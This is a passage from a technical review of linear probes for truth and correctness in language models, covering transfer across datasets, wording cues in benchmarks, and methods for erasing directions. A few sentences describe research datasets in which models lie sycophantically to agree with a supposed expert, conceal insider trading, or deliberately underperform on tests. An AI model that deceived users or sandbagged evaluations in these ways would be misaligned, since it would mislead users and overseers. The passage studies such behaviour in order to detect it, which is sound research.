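They describe pairs with a cosine below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but such pairs can still overlap a good deal. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two weight vectors that each consisted of a shared part and an unrelated part of equal length would have a cosine of exactly 0.5. By comparison, two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Random directions are an imperfect baseline because real activations vary mostly along a small number of dimensions, which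 is also why *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* treats the plain cosine as unreliable for comparing probes.

Azizian and colleagues also overreach when they call low similarity the cause of poor transfer, because a correlation can't establish cause. A correlation of 0.59 means that cosine similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer. Seven datasets give 42 combinations of training and test set but only 21 different cosines, since the cosine between two probes is the same in both directions. Transfer often differs between the two directions, as Orgad and colleagues found with trivia and mathematics, and no symmetric measure can explain that difference.

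Their next comparison used sparse probes, which replace the usual penalty on large weights with λ₁ Σ|wⱼ|. This penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the coordinates the probe still uses are called its support. Sparse probes performed about as well as ordinary ones. The supports of the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes overlapped by more than 30%, but for most pairs of probes the overlap was below 15%.

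The 15% overlap could mean that different tasks use different parts of the activation vector, or that the probes selected different coordinates carrying the same information. The good performance of the sparse probes suggests the second reading. If a small subset of coordinates does as well as all of them, much of the information about correctness is probably redundant, and several subsets might have worked. The penalty favours keeping only a few coordinates from any group that carries the same information, and slight differences in the data can change which ones are kept. To interpret the 15% figure, we need to know how much two sparse probes trained on the same task would overlap.

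Finally, Azizian and colleagues plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method designed to keep close neighbours together when showing high-dimensional points in two dimensions. Most tasks formed their own clusters, though the three general-knowledge datasets were partly mixed. The difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the difference between tasks. Azizian and colleagues suggest that this clustering is probably why probes fail to transfer.

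Separate clusters are not enough to produce that failure, however. Suppose the activation for an answer is

h = m + y·v + noise

where m is the average for the task, y is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and v is the same vector for every task. If the averages are far apart, the tasks will form separate clusters, but v will still separate right from wrong answers in each of them. Moving from one task to another only shifts every score by the same amount, which leaves AUROC unchanged, and AUROC is the measure that fell in these experiments. For AUROC to fall, the direction that separates right from wrong has to change, or other variation along the probe's direction has to increase. The t-SNE plots can't tell us whether either happened.

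### Neurons that predict errors in six domains

A more recent experiment addressed the same question for individual neurons. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of feed-forward neurons, units that respond to the text with varying strength and each add a fixed vector to the activation. Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons are enough to predict when a model will hallucinate, or give a false answer as if it were true. They found these neurons using general-knowledge questions.

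Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether such neurons also predict errors in other domains. They measured each neuron's contribution as its output multiplied by the length of the vector it adds, then trained sparse logistic regression classifiers on these contributions. They used five instruction-tuned models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and 1,000 questions from each of six domains:

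- general knowledge (TriviaQA)
- law, where the model picks the correct holding of a court case from five options
- finance, where it labels the sentiment of a sentence
- science, with four-option school exam questions
- morality, where it judges whether an action is acceptable
- code, where it decides whether a piece of software has a security flaw

The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test questions came from the same domain and 0.563 when they came from different domains. The gap appeared in every model and ranged from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. The table gives the averages across the five models.

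| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

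The classifiers barely worked on code even after training on it, so their failure to transfer to or from code means little. But the gap would remain without code, with averages of about 0.82 within a domain and 0.59 across domains.

The averages hide large differences between models. Classifiers trained on law and tested on morality average 0.552, but the score was 0.779 in Nemotron-Mini-4B, 0.747 in Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.256 in Phi-3.5-mini, where the classifier mostly ranked wrong answers above right ones. If the two domains used unrelated neurons, all these scores should be close to 0.5. Transfer can also depend heavily on which domain the classifier is trained on. In Mistral-7B, a classifier trained on general knowledge scored 0.742 on science, while one trained on science scored 0.393 on general knowledge.

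Individual scores may be unreliable because the test sets were small. Llama's test set for morality had only 26 items, and the classifier trained on general knowledge scored 0.876 on it, higher than the one trained on morality itself. Llama's score within finance was 0.890 in the main results but 0.662 in a robustness check. The overall average within domains changed much less, from 0.78 to 0.79, so the gap itself appears reliable.

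The best transfer was between law and science, especially in Mistral-7B, where it reached 0.873 one way and 0.845 the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains require structured logical reasoning, and that a model's errors in them come from the same circuits. But these were also the only two domains where the model chose from a list of four or five answers. Because each domain had only one dataset and one answer format, the experiment can't show whether the transfer came from the shared reasoning or the shared format.

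Neurons respond to the format of a question as well as to its subject, so comparing neurons doesn't rule out this kind of problem. Vaddi and Vaddi argue that it does, because the comparison looks at the model's internal computation and not just its behaviour. But if a model chooses "yes" too often in a yes-or-no task, for instance, neurons that promote "yes" will predict errors in that task, although they have no special connection with hallucination.

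Vaddi and Vaddi measured how much the selected neurons change when the task stays the same, which provides a baseline for the sparse probes of Azizian and colleagues. They retrained each classifier with five random seeds and measured overlap as the number of neurons that both versions selected, divided by the number that either selected. The average was 0.467, which for two sets of 100 neurons would mean about 64 in common. They reasonably take this as a sign of a genuine signal, but it also means that more than a third of the selected neurons changed even though the task did not. The 15% overlap that Azizian and colleagues found between different tasks is still low against that baseline, though much less striking than it would be against an expected overlap of 100%. The comparison is rough because one study selected neurons and the other selected coordinates of the activation vector.

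Vaddi and Vaddi also set the selected neurons' outputs to zero in three of the models. The hallucination rate within the same domain changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from chance. Tripling the outputs had no larger effect. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that these neurons mark hallucination but don't control it. If that's right, different domains could have different markers even if their errors had a common cause.

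### What differences between trained probes can show

A trained probe's direction depends on the task, the other features of the dataset and the training method. Two probes can therefore point in very different directions even when a single direction would work for both tasks.

Suppose activations have three coordinates, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. In two datasets, A and B, the first coordinate averages +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The second averages +3 for right answers and −3 for wrong ones in A, but is only noise in B. The third has those same averages in B and is only noise in A. The first coordinate is a shared truth direction, and each dataset also has a stronger signal of its own.

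Difference of means gives a direction of (1, 3, 0) for dataset A and (1, 0, 3) for dataset B. With enough data, logistic regression would find the same directions, because the noise is equal in every coordinate. The cosine between them is

(1·1 + 3·0 + 0·3) / (√10 · √10) = 0.1

The first coordinate alone would score an AUROC of 0.92 on both datasets, but neither probe relies on it much because each dataset also has a more predictive signal. Each probe scores almost 1 on its own dataset and about 0.67 on the other. By the standards of the experiments above, this would count as evidence of separate truth directions, even though one direction works well on both datasets.

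Probes can have low similarity even within a single task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared probes trained on the same statements with and without a prompt instruction to judge whether they were correct. For simple factual statements, the two probes were almost orthogonal, although for some of these statements transfer dropped sharply only at particular layers. Vaddi and Vaddi saw a similar effect when they asked models to reason step by step. On the same general-knowledge questions, the number of neurons selected rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini and fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-Mini-4B.

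Supporters of separate directions can answer part of this with a result from Azizian and colleagues, who found high similarity and good transfer between TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Their method can therefore find similar directions when the tasks are close enough, so noise in the training process can't explain all the low cosines. The result is a weaker answer to the three-coordinate example, because two sets of short general-knowledge questions probably share their dataset-specific signals too.

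Finding one probe that works on every dataset in its training mix would not settle whether those datasets share a truth direction. Azizian and colleagues trained such a probe on all seven datasets, and it did only slightly worse than the specialised ones. But they point out that adding up the seven specialised probes' weight vectors works about as well, as we would expect if the directions were independent. The same happens in the three-coordinate example. If we delete the shared coordinate, the two datasets have no truth direction in common, but the sum of their remaining directions still has an AUROC above 0.99 on both.

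Supporters of the task-specific view also need to explain which tasks share a direction, and they group tasks differently. Orgad and colleagues group them by skill, with factual recall as one of the skills. Biology questions depend largely on recalling facts, yet in the experiments of Azizian and colleagues they remained separate from the general-knowledge datasets. Vaddi and Vaddi propose grouping tasks by type of reasoning, based on a single pair of domains. Without an agreed rule for what counts as the same task, supporters can fit the view to almost any pattern of transfer after the fact. A stricter test would vary the subject, the skill and the answer format one at a time, for example by asking the same science questions with and without a list of options.

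## The case that probes read the dataset's wording

A more sceptical view is that a probe trained on one dataset often finds a feature of the wording, rather than the real, if narrow, signal of truth or correctness that both earlier views assume. Training favours any direction that separates the two labels. If a benchmark's correct answers contain "no" more often than its incorrect ones, a direction for negation will raise the probe's score. The probe will then fail on a dataset where negation has a different correlation with truth.

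Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, give an example of a direction that captures the wrong difference. They computed two directions from fifty multiple-choice science questions. One pointed from the activation for a question with no answer to that for the same question with its correct answer. The other pointed from the incorrect answers to the correct one. They used each direction to pick answers to new questions. In Gemma-2-2B, the first direction picked the correct answer 27.6% of the time, little better than guessing, and the second 66.5%. The first direction was more consistent across questions, but it mostly captured the presence of an answer.

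If the sceptical view is right, a classifier given only the wording should do nearly as well as a probe, and removing wording cues from the training data should change what the probe learns. Both predictions hold on some benchmarks, but the view is badly wrong about some of the best-known transfer results.

### Predicting correctness from six features

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured how well an answer's wording predicts whether it is correct. They used no language model and never showed their classifier the question. For each answer, they computed six numbers:

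- how many negation words it contains
- whether it opens with a negation
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct

They trained a logistic regression classifier on these numbers using the newer version of TruthfulQA, which has one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 790 questions. They kept both answers to a question on the same side of the split, and the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9%.

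Most of this signal comes from negation. Without the two negation features, AUROC falls to 0.592. It falls only to 0.707 without hedging, and to 0.674 without the last three features. The word "no" appears in 195 of the correct answers and 49 of the incorrect ones, while "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Suppose a classifier gave an answer a score of 1 if it contained "no" and 0 otherwise. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be

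1/2 + 1/2 × (195/790 − 49/790) ≈ 0.59

so a single word already separates the answers better than chance.

Namjoo and colleagues point out that negation is often appropriate in this benchmark, because the correct response to a misconception is often to deny it. The cue therefore follows naturally from the benchmark's purpose, but that doesn't make it any more useful on a dataset of science questions.

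The same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, where the cue is much stronger because incorrect answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. Without the features for length and word variety, AUROC drops to 0.544. Another benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval, and the features score 0.971 on those items.

High in-domain scores on HaluEval are therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth. The Llama-3.2-1B probe that scored 0.992 there is only about 0.02 above the six features. Cho and colleagues also trained probes on the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. These scored 0.977 on HaluEval, but only 0.579 on SciQ and 0.546 on CommonsenseQA. A model this weak is unlikely to have learned the answers to HaluEval's questions. Answer length is a simpler explanation for the high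 HaluEval score, although the model could in principle compare each answer with the supplied passage.

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on 13 benchmarks besides TruthfulQA. Some of them label something other than truth, such as whether one sentence follows from another.

| Benchmark | Content | AUROC from six features |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | correct and invented answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | medical answers | 0.821 |
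| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.641 |
| SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.591 |
| MultiRC | reading comprehension | 0.588 |
| SelfCheckGPT | text written by a language model | 0.580 |
| FEVER | factual claims | 0.578 |
| ANLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.559 |
| VitaminC | factual claims | 0.550 |
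| OpenBookQA | science questions | 0.542 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | everyday physical reasoning | 0.509 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.500 |

Only the first three have a strong cue, but two of those, HaluEval and TruthfulQA, are among the benchmarks that probing papers use most. The audit also gives only a lower limit on how much the wording can reveal. In FEVER, the six features reach 0.578, while a probe on GPT-2 reaches 0.837. Some of that gap may come from facts GPT-2 learned in training, but part of it probably comes from subtler features of the wording.

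### Pruning TruthfulQA to 476 pairs

Namjoo and colleagues then looked for the largest part of TruthfulQA in which the six features barely predict correctness. Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so they removed pairs one at a time. They gave each pair i the score

bᵢ = Σ |β_f| · |Δᵢ_f|

β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f. Δᵢ_f is the correct answer's value for that feature minus the incorrect answer's, divided by the feature's standard deviation. The sum includes only features where the pair's difference has the same sign as the average difference across the dataset. A high score therefore means that the pair strongly reinforces the dataset's overall pattern.

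For example, suppose that correct answers tend to have more negations and more words, and that the classifier's weights for these features are 1 and 0.2. In one pair, the correct answer is two standard deviations higher in negations than the incorrect one but one standard deviation shorter. The pair scores 1 × 2 = 2, because the length difference goes against the overall pattern and so adds nothing.

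The procedure has four steps:

1. Score every pair and remove the one with the highest score.
2. Recalculate the standard deviations and average differences, and retrain the classifier on the remaining pairs.
3. Repeat until the cross-validated AUROC is at or below 0.53.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that keep AUROC at or below 0.53, until no more will fit.

The last step restored 89 pairs, leaving 476 of the original 790 and an AUROC of 0.528. Retraining after each removal matters, because AUROC never fell below 0.583 when Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in that fixed order. Their method also removed more of the cue than AFLite, an older method that drops the pairs easiest to classify from text embeddings. AFLite left an AUROC of 0.603 at the same dataset size.

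The cleaned set covers the same 37 categories as the original but in different proportions. It keeps 78 of the 100 pairs in the general misconceptions category, but only six of 22 on superstitions and one of ten on politics. Across 14 language models, the ranking by accuracy on the cleaned set has a correlation of 0.915 with the ranking on the full set, a little lower than the average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. The cleaned set may still contain cues that the six features don't measure.

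### Training probes on the cleaned set

To find out whether the cue affects probes, Namjoo and colleagues built a test set of 131 questions that reverses the usual pattern. Correct answers are short and positive, while incorrect ones are longer and hedged, and open with a negation. For example, when the question is whether juice cleanses detox the body, the correct answer begins "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously", and the incorrect one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A language model wrote the answers for a second set of 131 questions, with no instruction to add or reverse the cues.

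They trained logistic regression probes on the activations of six language models, using the full TruthfulQA, random subsets of 476 pairs, or the cleaned set. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each probe scored the correct answer higher.

| Model | Reversed cues: full | Reversed cues: random 476 | Reversed cues: cleaned 476 | Natural wording: full | Natural wording: cleaned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
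| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 24.2 | 45.0 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 33.2 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 67.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 44.4 | 63.4 | 66.4 | 63.4 |

After training on the full benchmark, the Llama probe preferred the incorrect answer in almost three quarters of the reversed pairs. Cleaning the training data raised the accuracy of the first three probes by 15 to 21 points, while training on random subsets of the same size did not. The changes in the three Qwen probes were too small to rule out chance. No probe's accuracy changed significantly on naturally worded answers, so removing the cue did little harm.

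This is the most direct evidence that a probe can learn a wording cue from TruthfulQA. Small models may struggle to understand the reversed answers, which are contorted sentences, but that wouldn't explain why cleaning the training data helps. The probes were weak, though, and none was more than 68% accurate even with natural wording. Namjoo and colleagues also averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens, which may retain more about individual words than the more usual single vector from a middle layer. More typical probes could therefore depend less on the cue.

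### Wording as a baseline for transfer

A cue in the training data explains a probe's success on another dataset only if the cue also works there. Garg (2026) tested this for Marks and Tegmark's datasets in *How High Is 0.6?*. He trained classifiers on short runs of words and characters in the statements, without a language model, and applied them to other datasets in the same way as the probes. The probe figures are the accuracies Marks and Tegmark published for difference-of-means probes on LLaMA-2.

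| Training data | Test data | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the wording learned from one dataset is useless on the other, yet the probes are almost perfect. Garg expresses a probe's gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

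(probe − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

So in the first row, the probes achieve about 94% of the possible improvement over wording. The sceptical view doesn't explain these two results well.

The last row fits the view much better. A classifier that learns which numbers tend to come first in true "larger than" sentences will get every label wrong when the comparison is reversed. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model came close to that, with 7% accuracy. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model was only slightly more accurate than guessing.

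The baseline scored 0.35 on negated cities because it had memorised the city and country pairs in the original set. The negated set repeats every pair with "not" inserted and the label reversed, so a classifier that memorised the originals gets them wrong. A linear classifier, which memorised less, scored 0.47. The polarity direction that Bürger and colleagues found better explains why probes struggle with this transfer.

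In-domain scores can mislead even on these simple datasets. Wording alone predicts the label with 99% accuracy for "larger than" sentences and 97% for "smaller than" sentences, so a perfect probe score on either set is weak evidence that the probe detects truth. For most of the other datasets, predictions from wording are close to chance, with 46% accuracy for cities and 53% for statements about companies.

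A classifier that sees only wording can account for the accuracy of some published probes. Garg also examined probes that predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and economic status from a conversation. The wording-only classifiers scored between 0.92 and 0.98, about as well as the probes. Language models had written the conversations while playing users, and the classifiers relied partly on the style of the model that wrote them. When trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones by Llama-2-Chat, the classifiers scored only 0.76 to 0.90.

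A probe trained on several datasets could also rely on wording. Adding datasets should weaken a cue that differs between them, but not one they share. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the false answers for many of their tasks, so a probe could learn something about GPT-4's style across them. That would help it on any left-out dataset whose false answers also came from GPT-4. Testing a wording-only classifier on the same left-out datasets would show whether this happened.

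### Rewording the same statements

Another way to test whether probes depend on wording is to change how a statement is presented while keeping its meaning. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) did this with several probing methods, model families and datasets, and found that superficial changes made true and false statements harder to separate. The separation was no more robust in models that score well on standard benchmarks. It was more robust for some subjects than others, but the amount of pre-training data on a subject did not seem to explain the difference.

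*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* attributes the problem more to the language model than to the probe's training data. It concludes that models' internal representations of truth depend partly on how closely a statement resembles their pre-training text. If so, cleaning a benchmark would help only partly, because a probe trained on perfectly balanced data could still fail on unusual phrasing, where the model's own signal is weaker. Mishra and colleagues found that AUROC dropped when they changed the writing style of medical facts, which fits this explanation.

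*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* repeated Azaria and Mitchell's approach on more realistic text, including text the models generated themselves. It found that good results on the short, artificial sentences used in many early studies carried over only partly. Realistic text differs from those sentences in more than wording, so the lower scores don't show that wording was the cause.

### What the controls on TruthfulQA rule out

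Cho and colleagues argue, based on several checks, that their TruthfulQA probes don't depend on surface form. A classifier that used only length reached an AUROC of 0.54. Balancing the lengths of correct and incorrect answers lowered the probe's score by only 1.3%. The correctness labels also correlated only weakly (below 0.15) with general properties of the activations, such as their overall size.

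These checks handle length well, but the strongest cue in the TruthfulQA pairs that Namjoo and colleagues audited is negation, which remains after the lengths are balanced. The lengths in those pairs differ little to begin with, as correct answers average 9.4 words and incorrect ones 8.6.

Cho and colleagues also tested paraphrases, using Qwen2-7B. A probe trained on the original answers scored 0.926 on reworded answers to other questions. But the rewording only added an opening phrase, such as "To be precise" or "Simply put", so any "no" or "nothing" in the original answer was still there. The test therefore shows that the probe tolerates a new opening, but it can't show whether the probe needs the negation. The paper lists negation among the things it does not address.

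The two studies probably did not use exactly the same answers. Namjoo and colleagues used the 790 pairs in the benchmark's current file, which omits 27 of the original 817 questions because they have no designated best incorrect answer. Cho and colleagues used all 817 and don't explain how they chose the two answers to each, so the figure of 0.715 may not apply exactly to their data. But a similar imbalance is likely, because almost all the questions are the same and the cue comes largely from the kind of question.

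Even so, the six features can't account for the best probes' scores. On TruthfulQA, probes on Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.97 and those on Qwen2-7B reached 0.94, far above the features' 0.715. GPT-2's probes scored 0.80, which is much closer, and they barely worked on SciQ, so much of their TruthfulQA score may come from wording.

More flexible classifiers could still get more from the wording than a classifier limited to six features. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to choose between TruthfulQA's two answers without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time, but it could have used world knowledge as well as style, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A better check would be to train Cho and colleagues' probes on the 476 cleaned pairs, then test them on reversed cues.

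### What a probe adds to asking the model

If a probe reads information that the model doesn't express, it should do better than asking the model. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the answer's score, a method called P(True). They compared this method with a probe that measures how close an activation is to the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. The table gives AUROC on supplied answers.

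| Benchmark | Asking the model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

The probe has a large advantage on TruthfulQA and almost none elsewhere. In another comparison in the same paper, P(True) scores 0.64 for this model on TruthfulQA, which narrows the gap but leaves it large. Cho and colleagues attribute the gap to the benchmark's questions, which target misconceptions that models repeat with confidence, so a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is true.

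The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers, while the model had to judge them without any labelled examples. A probe could therefore learn that answers containing "no" are usually correct in this benchmark, even if the model can't tell which answer is right. The one benchmark in the table where the probe wins easily also has a strong wording cue. A fairer test would measure how much the activations add to the model's stated judgement and the six features combined.

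The same caution applies to the large gains in *Correctness Is a Direction*. Across five models, a direction computed from fifty labelled questions chose the right TruthfulQA answer 72% to 81% of the time, while choosing the answer with the most probable wording was right 29% to 40% of the time. But the probability of an answer's wording doesn't measure whether the model represents the answer as true, particularly when the wrong answer is a popular saying. When Armstrong and colleagues instead scored individual answers as correct or incorrect, the direction's AUROC was 0.693, against 0.578 for word probability.

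*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states improve a classifier that otherwise uses only information from the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, adding them raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the label depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. Hidden states alone were more accurate on this task than on the multiple-choice questions, but they added little because the classifier was already accurate without them. For Qwen, the identifier alone was enough for an AUROC of 0.983.

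A probe can gain little over features of the prompt even without such an obvious cue. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe that predicted whether answers were correct with classifiers that used only features of the prompt, including the question's category. The probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher than that of the best classifier across all questions, and 2.5 points lower on obscure ones. Scores varied by 3 to 6 points between splits of the data, so neither difference is reliable. The paper's explanation is that correctness depends on the world as well as the model, and the model may not represent whether its answer is correct. If it doesn't, a probe could lower its training error on questions the model can't answer only by using their wording or difficulty.

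## The case that general and task-specific directions coexist

A shared truth direction explains why probes trained on number comparisons work on Spanish translations. Separate directions and surface cues explain many of the failures. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, published in February 2026, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that both explanations can be true. They propose that a model has many truth directions that vary in generality. Some work for every kind of truth, some for a few kinds, and some for only one. Training a probe on a single dataset usually yields a mixture of them.

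Ying and colleagues argue that when a probe fails on a new dataset, training did not find a general direction, but the model may still have one. Likewise, when a probe transfers well, the model may still have task-specific directions that the probe didn't need. Both points are right, but they also mean that almost any pattern of transfer fits the hypothesis that the two kinds of direction coexist. Ying and colleagues therefore tried to extract general and specific directions separately.

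### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

They built datasets for five kinds of truth, with examples like these:

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
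| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on a described action | The opposite verdict |

Google's Gemini-3-Pro generated the first four sets, each with about 600 true and 600 false statements, and the researchers removed poor items by hand. Some false statements insert "not", while others change a number or a name, so negation alone doesn't reveal the label. The 4,000 ethical items come from an existing dataset of moral judgements.

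The other two datasets involve lying. For sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. An item counts as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert. For the expectation-inverted set, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then count as lies because they go against what the user asked for.

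Ying and colleagues also used three existing tests in which a model has a reason to deceive. In these, it conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms on a test, or lies while playing a role.

### One probe for every dataset

The main results come from logistic regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which read the average activation over the model's reply.

| Training data | Scored on | AUROC |
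|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | unseen items from the same dataset | above 0.95 |
| Definitional | empirical | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | the two lying datasets | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | the five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All datasets | each dataset | close to the best single-dataset probe |

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, and on some of the three deception tests. The scores among those five are probably slightly too high, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe that transferred best among them. But the gap between these scores and those on the two lying datasets is far too large to result from that choice alone.

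The last row shows that one direction can separate the labels in every dataset. But the probe was trained on all of them, so this result doesn't test whether the direction works on a dataset left out of training.

The direction also cannot track literal truth alone. A probe that did so would rank the expectation-inverted items backwards, because true statements are labeled as lies in those items. The probe must therefore also use something about the prompt, or about how the prompt changes the representation of the statement.

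The earlier comparison of seven tasks showed that adding up separate directions can also produce a probe that works on every task. Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction might be such a combination. Ordinary cosines can't show whether it is, because they are near zero even for some pairs of probes that transfer almost perfectly. A cosine weighted by the data's covariance predicts transfer much better.

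### Removing directions one at a time

To find more than one truth direction, Ying and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that repeatedly finds a direction and deletes it:

1. Train a linear probe and scale its weight vector to length 1, giving v.
2. Remove each activation's component along v, using h′ = h − (v·h)v.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations.
4. Repeat as often as needed.

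For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then v·h is 2 and h′ is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Because h′ has no component along v, a probe trained on such vectors must find a direction perpendicular to v. If that probe still separates true from false, the first direction did not contain all the information about truth.

Ordinary INLP doesn't sort directions by generality, so the researchers ran it in two stages. In the first, they trained each probe on all the datasets together and removed its direction. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and later ones also did well across datasets. After removing five general directions, they began the second stage, removing directions that smaller groups of datasets shared, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional sets.

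In the second stage, they ran INLP on each dataset separately, using what was left of the activations. The resulting directions were accurate on their own dataset, but most were near chance on the others. This is direct evidence that the activations contain dataset-specific information. Ordinary transfer tests would have missed it because probes trained on the original activations transferred so well.

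The general directions are harder to interpret, because the first stage would also count a sum of specific directions as general. The number of directions is also a poor guide to how many truth signals the model has, because INLP often leaves information behind. After Cho and colleagues removed 32 directions from Qwen2-7B, a probe on TruthfulQA still scored 0.75. A related method, which searches for the direction whose removal does the most damage, reduced the score to 0.51 by removing one direction.

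A direction that works on only one dataset may not represent truth at all. If Gemini tended to use certain wording in false definitions but not in false statements about fiction, that pattern would remain after the first stage and look like a truth direction specific to definitions. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written statements may contain such cues.

### Erasing one kind of truth

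The hypothesis also predicts directions that only some kinds of truth share. To look for them, Ying and colleagues used least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which removes all linearly readable information about a label while changing the activations as little as possible.

Let δ be the average activation of true items minus that of false ones, μ the average of all the activations, and Σ their covariance. For a true-or-false label, the erased activation is

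h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction measures how far an activation lies towards the true side. Its average is exactly 1 higher for true items than for false ones, so subtracting δ times the fraction gives both groups the same average. A linear probe trained on the result can do no better than one that ignores the activations. INLP doesn't guarantee this after one step, because a probe's weight vector usually isn't the right direction to remove.

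The experiment erased one kind of truth, applied the same change to every other dataset's activations, and retrained all the probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, as expected. The others remained nearly perfect on their own datasets, but some stopped working on datasets they had transferred to before.

A hypothetical case shows why this suggests that truth directions are partly shared. Suppose definitional, empirical and fictional statements share direction X, while definitional and logical statements share direction Y. A probe trained on definitional statements can use both directions, so it works on all four types. Erasing the direction that encodes truth in fictional statements removes X. A definitional probe retrained after that can use only Y, so it still works on definitional and logical statements but fails on empirical ones.

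The real failures varied with which kind was erased and which kind the probe was trained on. To summarise them, Ying and colleagues assigned each group of datasets a "capacity", meaning the amount of truth information that only that group shares. They modelled a probe's transfer from dataset A to dataset B as the sum of what the probe uses from every group containing both. If dataset E has been erased, groups containing E are left out of the sum. When fitted to the results with a penalty on total capacity, the model assigned the most capacity to groups of three to six datasets.

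The paper overstates this fit by calling it mathematical validation. There are many possible groups, the sum is a simplification, and the penalty favours shared capacity because one shared direction can account for many pairs of datasets at once. As in the paper's first point of logic, a retrained probe that stops transferring may have missed a broader direction that survived the erasure. Training one probe on all the remaining datasets after each erasure would test this.

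### Does the model use these directions?

A probe can find information that the model never uses when it writes an answer, a distinction from which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts. The usual test is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, as Marks and Tegmark did:

h′ = h + αd

If d represents truth and the model uses it, changing α should make the output more or less truthful.

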